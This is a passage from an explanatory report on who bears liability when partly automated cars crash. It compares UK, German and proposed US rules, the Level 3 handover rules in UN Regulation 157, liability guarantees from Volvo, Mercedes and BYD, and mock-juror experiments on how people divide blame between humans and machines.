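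The law relies mainly on the vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, to compensate victims. The keeper must pay for harm the vehicle causes even when not at fault, and a technical failure is generally no excuse, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service. The driver is also liable unless they can show they took proper care. Victims can claim directly from the insurer, so they don't have to wait while others argue about whether the driver or the software failed.

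Manufacturers bear less of this liability. Parliament's 2017 rules doubled the maximum compensation for crashes caused by automated driving, to €10 million for injuries and €2 million for property damage. But parliament rejected a proposal from the upper house to make manufacturers strictly liable, as keepers are, according to the reinsurer Gen Re. Ordinary product liability still applies, and an insurer that has paid a victim may try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

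So far the German rules have had little practical effect. Mercedes-Benz and BMW obtained approval for Level 3 systems, but in early 2026 they announced they would stop offering them. The parliament's research service gives high costs and low demand as the reasons.

### Ten seconds under the United Nations rule

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets technical standards for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. These systems may operate only on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and opposing traffic is physically separated. The original rule, in force since January 2021, limited them to 60 km/h. An amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h in January 2023.

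When the system issues a takeover request, it has to keep driving. It must turn off any entertainment on the car's own screens at once and make its warning more urgent within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which normally means slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. It must wait at least ten seconds after the request before beginning this, unless the system or the vehicle has a severe failure.

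When the ten seconds are up, the car should normally brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, so from 70 mph it would need about another eight seconds to stop. A driver who was reading would have about 18 seconds in total before the car came to a halt.

The system also has to check that the driver can respond. It must detect at least two signs of availability, such as eye blinks or deliberate head movements, within the past 30 seconds. If it doesn't, it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request.

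The regulation determines what a driver can reasonably expect of the car. This matters when deciding who is to blame and who pays, though the regulation doesn't settle either question. A driver who knows that an approved car will keep driving for ten seconds has good reason to spend a few seconds looking around before grabbing the wheel.

### A "computer driver" for US states

US law has a gap that the UK immunity would fill. A Level 3 car might run a red light and kill someone without asking its driver to take over. In *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023), the law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman use this case to argue that existing law is inadequate, although the industry repeatedly says it is enough for civil claims.

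The main proposal in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* is a state civil liability statute based on four operating modes. In conventional mode a person drives, and in autonomous mode the computer does. In supervisory mode, a person is partly responsible for keeping the car safe. Testing mode is for vehicles still under development, like the one that killed Elaine Herzberg. Supervisory mode is the "awkward middle" of the title, because it leaves room to dispute whether the computer or the person was supposed to prevent a crash.

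In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* (2024), Widen and Koopman propose that the law treat the system as a "computer driver" with a duty of care. A court could find it negligent whenever it drove less carefully than "an attentive and unimpaired Human Driver" would have in similar circumstances. The computer driver is a legal fiction and has no money, so in practice the manufacturer would pay.

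This would simplify many cases, because a jury could ask whether a person who drove through a stop sign into a parked car would be negligent, rather than hear experts argue over Autopilot's design, as the Benavides jury did. UK regulators assess a vehicle's overall safety before it goes on the road, whereas a US jury would judge how it drove in one crash, so a car could meet the British standard and still fail the American one.

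The proposed statute also has rules for moving responsibility from the computer to the person. After a takeover request, the person would get a grace period before the duty to avoid a crash passed to them. They could still be negligent if they failed to step in when they could reasonably be expected to know they should. In supervisory mode, the car would need effective driver monitoring so the person didn't become a moral crumple zone.

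Once the person's duties are clear, a court could reduce their damages for negligence, as comparative fault rules already allow. Widen and Koopman want to define that negligence precisely, so that manufacturers can't escape liability just because the interaction between person and machine was complicated. They also argue in *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023) that calling the system a driver would leave liability to the states. If the law treated it only as equipment, responsibility could shift to the federal government.

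### A crash four seconds after the request

Suppose a car is driving itself on a motorway at 70 mph while the person in the driver's seat reads. The system asks her to take over, and she looks up. Four seconds after the request, before she has touched the controls, the car hits a broken-down van in its lane.

| | UK Act | German law | Widen and Koopman's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the reader at fault? | Not for the driving, if the transition period is longer than four seconds | Only if she hesitated culpably | Probably not, if the grace period is longer than four seconds |
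| Who compensates the people in the van? | The car's insurer | The keeper, normally through an insurer | The manufacturer, if a careful person would have avoided the van |
| What could the company face? | Loss of its authorisation, or a fine | A product liability claim | A negligence claim |

The main reason to excuse her is that the car was still supposed to be driving. The UN regulation would have required it to keep driving for at least six more seconds, barring a severe failure, and it might only just have escalated its warning. The car was about 125 metres from the van when it made the request. It could have stopped in that distance by braking steadily at about 3.9 metres per second squared, which is gentler than the 5 that the regulation treats as an emergency. So if the system could detect the van when it made the request, it should have started to brake then.

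In Britain, she would rely on her immunity and the car's records. The regulator could suspend or withdraw the authorisation, since a single traffic infraction is sufficient grounds. In Germany, a court would probably not blame her for a four-second delay when the law had allowed her to read, especially if the car was approved under the ten-second rule. But she would have to show that she had taken proper care, and a judge who thought she was slow to look up could find against her. Under the American proposal, the jury would compare the car with an attentive human driver, who would very likely have stopped for a van in plain view.

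The laws differ more if she had been watching the van for several seconds and did nothing. She would then have had the knowledge and control that normally make someone blameworthy. A court could find her negligent under the American proposal, and under German law too if the danger made it obvious that the system shouldn't be in use. The UK Act would still protect her from prosecution for the driving. That is hard to defend in her case, but the rule also protects people who hesitated because they reasonably thought the car was about to brake, and after a crash a court may struggle to distinguish them from someone who simply did nothing.

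### Confusion about who is driving

All three approaches depend on the user knowing whether the car has taken over. Before Germany passed its law, the country's federation of consumer organisations (vzbv) warned in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017) of "great uncertainty" about what drivers may do during automated driving. The problem may be worse in a car that has both partial and conditional automation, because the steering wheel turns by itself in both modes.

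The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* protects people who couldn't reasonably have known that the government had suspended their car's authorisation. It gives no such protection to someone who wrongly believes the self-driving feature is on. If that person watches a film and the car hits someone, the law treats them like any other driver who was watching a film. This is fair if the car displayed its mode clearly, but much less fair if the display was confusing.

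Parliament tried to reduce such mistakes by reserving certain marketing terms for authorised vehicles and banning advertising that could confuse people about what a car can do. The government laid the detailed rules on marketing terms before Parliament on July 7, 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. These restrictions should help buyers, but a driver two hours into a trip needs a clear signal from the car.

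### Whether immunity makes people careless

Users who can't be prosecuted for the car's driving have less reason to pay attention to it, but this is a fairly weak objection to their immunity, because the law is meant to let them stop watching. Users who ignore a takeover request still risk their own lives and, once the transition period ends, their immunity. A user might respond more slowly because the car will stop by itself, but that would be true without immunity too.

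The objection is stronger when applied to companies. The Act allows fines and makes it an offence to give false safety information or withhold it. The offence is aggravated if someone dies or is seriously injured, and senior managers can be liable. This goes further than the Uber case, in which no manager was charged. But if a company is honest with the regulator and its car still kills someone through bad driving, there may be nobody to prosecute for the driving itself. That would be unjust if the company had been reckless and the only penalty was a fine it could easily afford, though an honest and careful company may not deserve punishment.

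### Why no single number of seconds is right

A fixed grace period gives users and courts certainty, but it suits some situations much better than others. Ten seconds is plenty for someone who is watching the road and has been told that the motorway exit is coming up, but it may be too short for someone absorbed in work who has to make sense of dense traffic in heavy rain.

A ten-second grace period is far longer than many hazards allow. A car at 70 mph covers about 310 metres in that time, and a mattress may fall off a lorry much closer than that. The car has to deal with the mattress itself, because no grace period can give the user time to do so. The ten-second rule mainly stops a manufacturer from handing control to the user just before a crash and then blaming them for it.

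Regulators could set a minimum of ten seconds and require more when the handover can be foreseen or the car detects that the user is absorbed in something else. The UK's "long enough" standard would permit this, and the UN rule already requires earlier requests for planned events such as a motorway exit. After a severe failure, the car may be unable to keep driving for ten seconds. The user should then be judged by what a person could do in the time available, as the UK rule on bad handovers already provides for users who manage to take control.

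## Company promises to pay when the system is in charge

Some manufacturers have offered to take responsibility without waiting for a law like the UK's, which takes years to come into force. Volvo did so in 2015, Mercedes-Benz in 2022, and the Chinese manufacturer BYD in 2025 and 2026. Some of these promises also allowed drivers to stop watching the road, while others were only promises to pay.

### Volvo's "full liability"

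Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, made the company's promise in a speech in Washington in October 2015. Volvo's announcement, *US urged to establish nationwide Federal guidelines for autonomous driving*, was mainly a request for national rules, but in one sentence the company said it would accept "full liability" whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Volvo didn't name a model, define the mode, or explain whether "full" included a driver's legal costs or a criminal charge.

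Ben Gardner, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Volvo to 'accept full liability' for collisions involving its autonomous vehicles*, thought Volvo wanted to remove uncertainty about who would be responsible after a crash. At the time, the manufacturer, the driver or the maker of a component could have been responsible. Knowing whom to sue would help a victim. But Harris, in *Why You Shouldn’t Worry About Liability for Self-Driving Car Accidents*, argued that all makers of autonomous vehicles would be liable for their mistakes anyway.

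The promise also applied to very few people. According to CarAdvice's *‘Very significant’: The Mercedes-Benz decision that could fast track autonomous cars*, it had major exemptions and mostly concerned official trials, not cars on sale. Volvo then did less testing than Mercedes.

### What Mercedes accepted

Mercedes made its promise for Drive Pilot, a conditional automation system that went on sale in Germany in May 2022. Press reports differ on what the promise covers. Road & Track reported in March 2022 that Mercedes would accept full legal responsibility whenever Drive Pilot was active. WardsAuto's *Mercedes-Benz Takes Legal Responsibility for Its Level 3 Technology* describes a narrower commitment, covering crashes caused by technological malfunctions. Mercedes had made a similarly limited promise in 2015, accepting liability if its technology was at fault, according to The Christian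 Science Monitor's *Who's at fault when a self-driving car crashes*.

The two versions give different results if the system works as designed but the car still causes an accident. Suppose a car using Drive Pilot runs over a piece of metal too small for its sensors to detect, and the metal flies into another car. Nothing has malfunctioned, so Mercedes would pay under the first version but perhaps not under the second.

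Road & Track also told readers that they would no longer be legally liable for the car's operation while Drive Pilot was on. But a manufacturer can't remove a driver's liability by announcing it. Although it can agree to pay the driver's damages and legal fees, the victim can still sue the driver, and prosecutors can still bring charges unless a law stops them, as the UK's immunity for users would. The lawyers Nelson and Niehaus (2022) called Mercedes's commitment "practically illusory" in its effect on American consumers and insurers. That seems right legally, though a driver who is sued would much rather have Mercedes pay.

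The conditions were strict, and in practice they limited Drive Pilot to traffic jams. In the United States, it worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph, according to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. It also needed another vehicle in front to follow. California's permit excluded construction zones, heavy rain and fog, and required owners to watch a video about the system before Mercedes would activate it, according to the state's DMV.

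### BYD's two guarantees

On July 9, 2025, BYD promised to cover losses from automated parking by cars in China with its God's Eye driver-assistance system. According to Reuters' *BYD makes safety pledge for cars with proprietary assisted driving in China*, BYD called its automated parking equivalent to Level 4, at which nobody has to watch. On May 28, 2026, BYD (2026) added a guarantee for city driving with Urban Navigate on Autopilot, a Level 2 feature that requires the driver to keep watching.

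| | Parking guarantee | City driving guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Owners of any car with God's Eye, including second-hand buyers | New buyers with the A or B version, and existing owners who upgrade to version 5.0 |
| Duration | Life of the car | One year |
| What BYD pays for | Repairs, damage to other people's property, and injuries | The same, when the BYD car is at fault |
| Upper limit | None | None |
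| Effect on the owner's insurance premium | None | None |

Both guarantees therefore go well beyond repair costs. But BYD's English announcement promised to cover "all resulting economic losses" from city driving, which is broader than the detailed terms. *车企集体推出智驾“兜底”服务，但真能“兜”得住吗？* (周 and 周, 2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper Economic Observer, lists lost earnings, the car's loss of value, compensation for mental distress, fines and criminal liability among the things such guarantees leave out. If the exclusion of lost earnings applies to victims as well as owners, a driver could still owe a badly injured pedestrian a great deal. The owner would need ordinary insurance as well as the guarantee.

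BYD can also refuse to pay if the driver was drunk, speeding or unlicensed, used the car as a taxi, covered a sensor, or turned the system on despite a fault warning. Most of these exclusions are fair, because the driver can easily avoid them. The exclusion for extreme conditions such as torrential rain is harder to apply, because a driver who starts out in light rain can't be sure when the cover stops. The requirement to take over "in time" when warned is also harder to apply, because BYD doesn't say how many seconds that allows.

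Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that the first claim came one day after the launch. A car from Denza, a BYD brand, was driving itself through Shenzhen when it hit the car in front. The system made no emergency manoeuvre, and the driver braked only as the cars collided. BYD investigated and agreed to pay within 24 hours. Few people would get money from an insurer or a court that quickly after a disputed crash.

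### Where a promise adds to the law

BYD's chairman, Wang Chuanfu, said that manufacturers have to accept liability only at Level 3 or 4, and that accepting it at Level 2 showed confidence in the technology, according to electrive's *BYD introduces damage cover for driver assistance system in China* (2026). His claim about Levels 3 and 4 is too general, since German law makes the vehicle's keeper pay first even at Level 3. But Wang was right that BYD had taken on a cost that would normally fall on the driver. In early 2026 China's Supreme People's Court ruled that a driver who turns on an assistance system is still the one driving and has to keep the car safe.

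BYD's city guarantee commits the company to pay more than the law requires, but drivers must still watch the road. Drive Pilot did roughly the reverse, since German law already let its users look away and already provided compensation for victims. Mercedes's promise therefore mainly affected whether the keeper's insurer could recover the money from Mercedes without a long dispute over a defect.

A promise is also easier to change than a statute. BYD's city guarantee lasts a year, and the first owners to receive it will lose it in late May 2027 unless BYD renews it. Ye Zhengping, an industry analyst quoted by 周 and 周, warns that weaker companies may copy the guarantees to sell cars and tighten the terms once claims increase. Chinese manufacturers have made similar promises about battery fires. Some owners received compensation, but others got nothing because the criteria were unclear or the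 data were missing.

Rival companies offer more limited protection. Yinwang, which Huawei controls, covers motorways as well as city streets, with a limit of 3 to 5 million yuan (roughly $420,000 to $700,000). XPeng's plan costs 239 yuan a year and pays up to 1 million yuan after the owner's insurance has paid. It also covers crashes up to five seconds after the system switches off, and the more generous guarantees should do the same. Without such a rule, the driver could have to pay for a crash if the system switches off just before impact.

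### Why conditional automation sold badly

Mercedes no longer offers Drive Pilot on the two models that had it. The new S-Class, launched in January 2026, and the revised EQS both lack it, according to 快科技's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026). American customers had paid $2,500 a year for the system, which stops working when traffic clears. Fortune (2024) gives a European price of 5,000 to 7,000 euros for three years.

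BMW's experience was similar. heise's *Autonomous Driving* reports that from March 2024 BMW charged 6,000 euros for its Level 3 system, which worked at up to 60 km/h on motorways. BMW dropped it from the 2026 version of the 7 Series, citing limited benefit to customers and a lack of demand. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) adds that BMW had managed, but not solved, the problem of handing control back to the driver.

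Both companies now favour systems that drive in many more places but require the driver to supervise. BMW's Level 2 system allows hands-off driving on motorways at up to 130 km/h, more than twice the speed of its Level 3 system, and costs a fraction as much, according to S&P Global Mobility (2026). Mercedes's MB.Drive Assist Pro can change lanes, respond to traffic lights and handle junctions in cities. It is already available in China and North America. La Rocco reports in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* that Mercedes planned to introduce it in Stuttgart and Munich at the end of 2026.

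Mercedes was planning a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph, according to WardsAuto. But in November 2026 its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, said the company would skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4, which he expects to reach mass production only after 2030. For now, Mercedes sells no new car in which the company takes responsibility while the driver reads. It is testing Level 4 robotaxis based on the S-Class in Abu Dhabi. BYD plans a version of God's Eye for Levels 3 and 4, according to 财经网's *比亚迪率先承诺为城市领航安全兜底 开创全民城市领航时代* (2026), but BYD's current guarantees don't cover that version.

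### Does willingness to pay make a system safer?

The argument for voluntary liability is that paying for every crash gives a company a reason to prevent crashes. The company can improve the system or stop it from running where it performs badly. Tesla had less reason to do either when it let Autopilot steer on Card Sound Road, because it could expect the driver to bear the loss. Mercedes restricted Drive Pilot to easy conditions, which fits the argument, although regulators would have required many of the same limits.

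BYD's parking guarantee suggests a company may also promise to pay because it knows the risk is small. Li Yunfei, BYD's head of public relations, said its engineers had put the probability of a parking accident at less than one in a million, according to Deep News' *Li Yunfei* (2025). The chairman then extended the guarantee to all existing cars without waiting for a planned software update.

If the figure means one accident per million parking manoeuvres, the guarantee costs BYD very little. A million cars parking themselves twice a day would have at most about 730 accidents a year. At an assumed 10,000 yuan per accident, BYD would pay 7.3 million yuan a year, or about a dollar per car.

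A promise that costs a company little is good evidence of safety if the cost is low because the system rarely hits anything, since a company with a worse system would find the same promise expensive. If the cost is low because the terms exclude most crashes, the promise is mainly advertising. BYD's parking guarantee looks closer to the first kind, and Volvo's 2015 promise closer to the second. Companies could show which kind they are offering by publishing how far their cars drove with the feature on, how many crashed, and how many claims they paid and refused.

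The incentive is weaker when the company also decides who qualifies for payment. BYD holds the driving data, judges whether the driver followed the rules, and pays if it decides that they did. 周 and 周 point out that owners have no independent way to read the data. A company in this position can save money by making the car safer or by finding more drivers at fault. Letting an outside examiner read the records would largely remove the second option.

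Voluntary liability also gives a company a reason to leave the market. Internet Info Agency (2026) lists manufacturers' liability during Level 3 driving among the cost pressures behind Mercedes's decision. Liability probably mattered less than weak demand, but both made leaving more attractive. A manufacturer can sell a Level 2 system that works on far more roads, charge less for it and leave the driver responsible. A company that volunteers to pay competes with others that don't, so a law that applied to all of them would make the incentive more dependable.

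### Whether drivers relax

BYD wants people to use its systems more. It says the share of owners using automated parking rose from 21 to 93 percent after the guarantee, with almost no accidents (China Daily, *BYD offers to cover losses from assisted-driving accidents*, 2026). Some of that rise may have come from the large software update BYD announced the same day as the guarantee. More use also gives BYD more data to improve the system.

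This is fairly harmless in a car park, but city driving still needs someone to watch the road. Gasgoo's *BYD "Underwrites" City Navigation*, which praises the guarantee, predicts that companies will compete to "make users feel safe enough to take their hands off the wheel." Ye worries that drivers who hear that the manufacturer will pay may become less alert and crash more in the short term. BYD does require drivers to complete training and pass a test before using the system in cities. A driver who looks away still risks injury and prosecution, and may lose the cover. But people text while driving despite similar risks, so these risks can't be relied on to keep drivers attentive.

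Nobody appears to have measured how the guarantee affects drivers' attention. BYD is well placed to do so because owners' cover starts on different dates and lasts a year. If drivers watched the road noticeably more in the month after their cover ended than in the month before, the guarantee had probably been making them careless.

### What the money leaves undecided

A driver can deserve blame even when a company pays all the costs. 周 and 周 describe a Chinese driver whose car, with its assistance system on, hit a stationary roadworks vehicle at 108 km/h, badly breaking a passenger's arm. The driver had both hands on the wheel, but the car reacted only 9 metres from the vehicle, about 0.3 seconds before impact. The driver was found fully responsible. A guarantee might have covered the passenger's treatment, but the driver's fault would still depend on how long the roadworks vehicle was visible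 and whether the driver was looking.

BYD's payment in Shenzhen also doesn't show that the company was to blame for the crash, because it had agreed to pay whenever its car was legally at fault and the driver had followed the rules. The payment doesn't excuse BYD either if the system had a known weakness in heavy traffic. Fast private payment may even make such a weakness harder to discover, since a fully compensated owner has little reason to ask why the car didn't brake. Other drivers would benefit from knowing the reason, so a company that offers to pay should also have to report what went wrong.

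## Experiments on whom people blame when a person and a machine both miss the danger

A company can pay for a crash without anyone deciding who was to blame. Those who do decide are often ordinary people, either jurors or members of the public who read the news. To study how such people judge, researchers have invented accidents, varied who or what made the mistake, and asked how much blame each party deserves.

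### Two drivers, one pedestrian

In the best-known of these experiments, reported in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described cars with two drivers. The main driver controlled the car, and the backup driver watched and had to step in if the main driver made a mistake. Either could be a person or a machine. A machine with a human backup resembles Autopilot, while a person with a machine backup resembles someone driving with a more powerful version of emergency braking.

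Each participant read two stories, both ending in a pedestrian's death. In one, both drivers missed the danger. The main driver stayed in a lane where someone was walking, and the backup driver didn't swerve. In the other story, only the backup driver made a mistake, by steering out of a safe lane and into a pedestrian. Participants rated how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death, both on 100-point scales. The researchers combined the two ratings.

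The first study used 786 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. An earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), gives the average ratings for the story in which both drivers missed the danger.

| Main driver | Backup driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of backup driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 74 | 74 |
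| Person | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Person | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

When a person and a machine shared the car, participants blamed the person more, whichever of them was driving. The person's blame rating hardly depended on the partner, but the machine's was 11 to 15 points lower with a human partner than with another machine. In a second study, a machine driving alone got a blame rating of 76, the same as a person driving alone, but its rating was 60 when a person had the job of supervising it.

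Having a human partner mostly reduced the blame people placed on the machine, without making them blame the human much more. This effect is milder than Elish's moral crumple zone. The difference would matter less in a court that divides fault by percentage, because any share the manufacturer avoids must go to someone else.

When only the backup driver made a mistake, participants in the first study rated it between 81 and 87, whether it was a person or a machine, so they weren't simply lenient towards machines. Low expectations of the machine don't explain the result either, because participants rated people and machines as equally competent. The researchers suggest that people may be unsure whether a machine can be blamed at all, but they leave the question open.

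### The prediction about juries

Awad and colleagues ran five studies. The last column of the table shows how many more points the person received than the machine when both made a mistake.

| Study | Participants compared | Story | Extra blame for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786, Mechanical Turk | Nobody had to die | 17 |
| 2 | 382, Mechanical Turk | Nobody had to die | 17 |
| 3 | 389, Mechanical Turk | One death or five | 4 |
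| 4 | 375, Mechanical Turk | Like study 1, as a news article | 11 |
| 5 | 2,000, nationally representative | Like study 1, as a news article | 3 |

The third result is fragile. The 2018 version reported no reliable difference in that study, and the difference appeared only after the researchers dropped the participants who had rated the car's programmer.

Awad and colleagues predicted from these results that juries would be "biased to absolve the car manufacturer of blame" when both driver and car had made mistakes. Manufacturers would then feel too little pressure to improve their designs, so national regulators might have to set the safety standards. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, was more cautious in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, saying that "perhaps the courts" would tend to absolve the technology.

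The fifth study is the best guide to juries, because jurors come from the general public and not from Mechanical Turk, and it found a gap of only 3 points. It used the same mock news articles as the fourth study, so the drop from 11 points to 3 probably has more to do with who took part than with what they read. "Absolve" is also too strong a word, since the machine's average rating was near 50 or higher in both of the first two studies. The Benavides jury didn't absolve Tesla either, since it put a third of the fault on the company. Axios' *Tesla Autopilot verdict sends a chill across the industry* (2025) reported that verdict as a warning to every carmaker selling similar systems. A 3-point gap is weak support for a claim about juries in general, though one verdict can't refute it.

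### Studies that found more blame for the machine

Other researchers have found the opposite bias. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* describes an earlier study of partly automated cars in which participants were more likely to blame the automation and its manufacturer than the driver. In *Road rage against the machine* (2025), people rated a machine driver as more blameworthy than a human driver who did identical harm, and the language model GPT-4 gave similar ratings. In an experiment with 2,647 people, Awad, Lagnado and colleagues also found more blame for automated vehicles under some conditions. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles*, 396 participants put little blame on the users of fully automated cars and a lot on manufacturers and the government.

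Some of these results are compatible with the 2020 paper because they come from comparing a car driven by a machine with one driven by a person, while Awad and colleagues mainly compared a person and a machine in the same car. Someone could judge a driverless car more harshly than a human driver and still think that a person supervising a car deserves more blame than the car does. But this difference can't explain the result of the study of partly automated cars, in which a person and a machine also shared control.

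In *Who's to Blame*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found across three studies that participants blamed whoever had broken a norm, whether that was a person or a machine. In the third study, the more participants blamed one, the less they blamed the other. Taken together, the experiments don't support a general prediction that juries will favour or punish manufacturers. The most consistent finding is that people blame whoever made a mistake, and when both did, the details of the story affect how people divide the blame.

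### What happens to blame that a machine can't bear

Participants in these experiments can blame the car, which a real jury can't do because a car can't be a defendant. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, tested how people reassign blame when they can't assign it to the machine. They gave 199 American mock jurors stories about harm involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping scam and the deletion of a company's files. The jurors first divided fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it, and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that the AI could not legally bear any fault and asked them to divide it again.

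In the first round, about 36 percent of the jurors put some fault on the AI. One of them assigned 10 percent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. In the second round, this juror had to reassign the AI's 15 percent, and gave the victim 25 percent, the company 30 and the user 45. The company's share fell even though it had deployed the AI.

How often the company got too little blame depends on how much of the AI's fault it ought to take over. If it should take all of it, as an employer usually does for an employee, it got too little in 71 of 97 judgments (73 percent). If the AI's fault should be spread in proportion to everyone's original shares, the company got too little in 26 of 95 judgments (27 percent). The second standard is more cautious, because a juror who meets it may only be keeping the other parties' shares in the same ratio. Even so, some of the blame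 that people put on "the car" in a survey might fall on the driver in court.

Most US states bar plaintiffs who were mostly at fault from recovering damages. Nguyen and colleagues told some jurors about rules of this kind and showed them how their percentages would affect the payment. The jurors rarely moved a party's share of the fault across the cutoff. But Nguyen and colleagues also cite Best and Donohue, who found in data from real trials that juries in states with such a bar were less likely to assign the victim more than half the fault. Those states may differ in other ways, so the bar may not be the reason.

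### When the AI sees what the radiologist missed

A machine that watches alongside a person can also produce evidence that the person should have noticed the danger. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues published a study of this in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist. Some read about a missed brain bleed, and others about a missed abnormality in the chest that led to a patient's death. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions of the story. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

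| What the jurors learned | Brain bleed | Chest |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1 percent of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34% | 56% |
| The AI caught it | 73% | 79% |
| The AI caught it, but half of the scans it flags are normal | 49% | 73% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the case. Adding an AI that caught the bleed raised the share of participants who sided with the patient by 17 percentage points. Adding an AI that missed it lowered the share by 6 points, a drop that could be due to chance. Bernstein said that missing something the AI finds "could be worse" for radiologists than missing it with no AI.

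The harsher judgment is partly fair, because a radiologist who sees a flag has more reason to look again than one who gets no warning. That makes the radiologist more to blame for missing the bleed. The same reasoning applies to a driver who ignores a collision warning, but not to one whose car detects a hazard but gives no warning, as McGee's did.

Adding an AI doesn't necessarily increase a radiologist's total legal risk, because it also prevents mistakes. Suppose a radiologist working alone would miss 100 bleeds and every patient sued. At the study's rates, jurors would side with 56 of the patients. If an AI flagged 60 of those bleeds and the radiologist accepted 45 flags and overruled 15, 55 bleeds would still be missed, and jurors would side with about 31 patients. The radiologist would have to overrule about 50 of the 60 flags before the AI increased the total risk. But missing a bleed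 after overruling a flag is riskier than an ordinary miss, which gives radiologists a reason to accept flags they think are wrong and order unnecessary tests.

Jurors who were told the AI's error rates were more lenient toward the radiologist in the brain-bleed case, but in the chest case the effect was small enough to be chance. Greater leniency makes sense when the radiologist agreed with an AI that is wrong about only 1 percent of the scans it clears. It is harder to justify when the AI flagged the scan, even if half its flags are false, because a 50 percent chance of a brain bleed is a very good reason to look carefully. Jurors may have taken the 50 percent figure to mean that the AI was unreliable. A parent who ignored a rear-seat chime could argue much more convincingly that the warning was unreliable, since almost every chime is unnecessary.

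### Overruling the machine

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked American participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how reasonable it was for a doctor to accept or reject an AI's advice about a chemotherapy dose. The patient was harmed in every version of the scenario.

The doctor who gave a nonstandard dose got an average rating of 5.16 if the AI had recommended that dose and 4.74 if it had recommended the standard one. The gap was larger among the 248 German doctors in the study, at about 0.8 points, but the German public showed almost none. The doctors' ratings matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts in malpractice cases, and the AI's advice may influence those experts at least as much as it influences jurors.

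Doctors may be able to protect themselves by showing they used their own judgment. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that in 2026 Bernstein's team gave nearly 300 mock jurors another case in which the AI flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist dismissed it. Nearly 75 percent of jurors found a failure of care when the radiologist looked at the scan only after the AI had flagged it. That fell to 53 percent when the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result.

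The second radiologist read the scan twice and missed the bleed both times, yet jurors were more forgiving, presumably because two readings look careful. Reading every scan twice takes time that the AI might have saved, so a hospital that wants the savings may ask its radiologists to read each scan only once, which leaves them most exposed to liability. This adds to the worry that clinicians become liability sinks for AI. According to AJMC (2026), the researchers did not test whether a double reading helps when the AI also misses the problem.

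### From online ratings to real verdicts

Most of these participants read a short story online and answered alone, without hearing witnesses or lawyers or having to agree with other jurors. The experiments are therefore better at showing that a detail changes people's judgments than at predicting how often a radiologist would lose in court. The rise from 56 to 73 percent is good evidence that the AI's finding counts against the radiologist, but either percentage could be quite different after a real trial.

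The form of the question can also affect the answer. *The Double Standard of Ownership*, a paper on how people blame those in authority and their subordinates, warns that asking about both parties may prompt people to compare them. Awad and colleagues asked participants about both the person and the machine, and participants may have rated the machine lower because the two ratings were on the same page. A court makes the same comparison when it divides fault, but not when a prosecutor charges only the driver.

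*Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability* (Cho et al., 2026) describes a much larger experiment, completed in March 2026, with 6,200 people in South Korea. Participants watched animated crashes and divided the fault, some in legal terms and others in everyday language about responsibility. If the two groups gave similar answers, ordinary blame ratings would be a safer guide to legal judgments.

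People's opinions about blame matter more directly to legal liability than to moral responsibility, because juries help decide what counts as reasonable care. But even if an experiment predicted jury verdicts perfectly, it would not show that they were fair. Most people might wrongly blame a supervising driver who had no time to act, for example.

### Fire crews and automated ambulances

People who do a job may judge it differently from the public. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, surveyed 34 staff at one fire station in Himeji, Japan. They asked the staff to imagine a self-driving ambulance whose crew don't need to touch the wheel or pedals, and to say who would be most responsible if it crashed.

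| Most responsible for a crash | Ordinary driving | Emergency driving |
|---|---|---|
| The crew on board | 21 | 19 |
| The driving system or its manufacturer | 8 | 9 |
| The fire department | 5 | 6 |

Eighteen of the 34 respondents chose the crew in both situations, and on average they gave it about 85 percent of the responsibility. This is surprising because a crew can hardly watch the road while treating a patient. Respondents trusted the ambulance less and felt more anxious about it in emergencies, but 30 of them still named the same party in both situations.

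The survey is too small to show what fire crews in general think, and only one respondent had ever used a highly automated driving service. The survey also left out how the crash happened and whether the crew could have intervened. Yamaguchi works for the Himeji Fire Bureau, which may have made staff reluctant to name their own department. "Responsible" is also ambiguous, and some respondents may have meant the crew's role responsibility rather than blame.

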